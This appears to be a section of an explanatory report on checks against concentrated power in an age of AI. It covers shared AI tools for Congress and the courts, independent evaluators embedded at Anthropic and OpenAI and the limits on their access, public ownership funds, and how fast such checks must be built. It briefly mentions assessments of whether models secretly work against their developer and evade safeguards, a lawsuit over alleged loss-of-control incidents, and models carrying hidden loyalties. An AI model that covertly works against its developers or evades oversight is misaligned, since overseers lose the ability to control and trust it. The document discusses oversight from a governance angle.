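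Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the Forethought report, wants several branches of government to have the best AI systems. A congressional committee or a court could then check an agency's claims with a model as good as the agency's own. Today Congress has few experts of its own. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The House began giving staff Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, but an office assistant doesn't let them see inside a frontier laboratory. Shared oversight would probably fail first where one party controls every branch, or where the executive classifies information the other branches need. Law-following AI could help within the executive, but someone outside the executive would still have to check it.

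### Evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders had often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how well a company monitors the models its own staff use.

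More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) within a week or so of the pledges. The letter calls for evaluators to control what they write and to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators might "not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

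Anthropic has come closer to its promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR's November report was heavily redacted, which shows how much this exception can cover.

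Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs permission to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report. Accenture, another evaluator, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. That arrangement conflicts with the open letter's conditions.

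OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four assessors.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
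| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six people and four months for its assessment, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships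 with them.

If an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo may publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

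Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Staff who can't tell which account is right may worry that talking to evaluators could get them fired too.

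Critics worry about the evaluators as well as the companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators share funders and personnel with one another and with the industry. One METR board member, for example, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Shared funders could give several evaluators the same blind spots, but they have not prevented evaluators from criticizing companies. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

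Even with full access, evaluators would still face the scientific problem of predicting from tests how a model will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that this is very hard. The volume of material is another difficulty. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and one investigator said the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident.

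Embedding independent evaluators in AI companies will most likely fail when a company dislikes a finding and limits the next evaluation. The owner of an American nuclear plant cannot ask the government inspectors stationed there to leave, and their agency can shut down the reactor. Embedded AI evaluators, who are often compared to those inspectors, can only publish their findings unless somebody with legal power acts on them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over an alleged 80 incidents involving loss of control. Independent evaluators' findings could help a court decide such a case if OpenAI had given them access to the relevant evidence.

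### Owning a share of AI

If AI replaces workers, they could still have influence as owners. In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares to a fund for all adult citizens. If a company paid by issuing new shares, the fund would own about 22% of it after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

No country has adopted the plan. The nearest American programme is much smaller. Since July 2026 the government has been putting $1,000 into investment accounts for eligible children born from 2025 to 2028, which gives them a small stake in the stock market.

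Shares bring income but not necessarily power. Mark Zuckerberg owns around 13% of Meta's shares but controls about 61% of the votes, so its other shareholders cannot remove him. If a public fund held the shares, citizens would also depend on whoever ran it. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut, though Alaskans could still vote him out. An ownership plan will protect people better if they hold voting shares in their own names, but those who need money may sell their shares.

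### Keeping pace or building early

Optimists think AI's wide availability will let society keep up without much advance planning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that organisations take decades to change how they work, so there should be time to adapt. They also think restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power. Good open-weight models support their view, since unions and newspapers can use systems nearly as capable as those of the organisations whose power they check.

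Davidson expects the availability of AI models to matter less once AI can do AI research, because the leading company could pull far ahead and might never sell its best models. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks countries will have less need for healthy and empowered citizens. On this view, people should secure new checks while employers and governments still need workers and citizens. For a similar reason, the employees who signed July's open letter wanted preparations to be made before a crisis.

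Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to reduce workers' bargaining power more slowly than Davidson fears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers can now stop 80% of a government's work and need to be able to stop 50% to win a concession. If AI lowers their share by 8 percentage points a year, they have three years and nine months, so a union that takes three years to organise can still bargain. If the share falls by 16 points a year, they have less than two years, and the union will be ready too late.

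Nobody knows how quickly AI will shift the balance of power, but some counterweights take much longer to build than others. A newspaper can adopt a better AI system in weeks, but a law that guarantees evaluators access may take years, and a public fund would need a decade to acquire a fifth of a company. The argument for waiting is therefore reasonable for tools but weak for legal rights and ownership. People would also need concessions that outlast their bargaining power. A right that courts enforce can last longer than a three-year contract like Oakland's.

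Hadshar argues for reinforcing existing checks. In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances had evolved over centuries to work at human speed and might not work against vast AI workforces. She favours better AI tools for understanding events, particularly for groups such as journalists and judges, and good AI for several branches of government. She doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote, but she worries that biased AI systems could help choose the candidates, who would compete over state payments while a small group made the important decisions.

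Qureshi replied, as a sceptic might, that most people would lose from such an outcome and are unlikely to give up political rights that earlier generations fought for. She also asked whether the remedies would stop power from concentrating or merely change who held it. Hadshar accepted much of the second objection. Government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to abuse their own power. Auditing models for secret loyalties could even remove a safeguard that a company had hidden in them to disable them if a government misused them. Tools that help citizens coordinate could also help plotters.

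In response to the first objection, Hadshar says people may not notice what is happening in time to coordinate. She still sees hope, because many people each have a little power today and AI could make it easier for them to act together. She also says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its present level, so her case depends on AI continuing to improve, a forecast that sceptics need not accept.

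The objection about shifting power is strongest against measures that give a single body more control, and weaker against those that give several bodies the same information. If Congress, the courts and the press all receive an evaluator's full report on a developer, none of them gains power over the other two.
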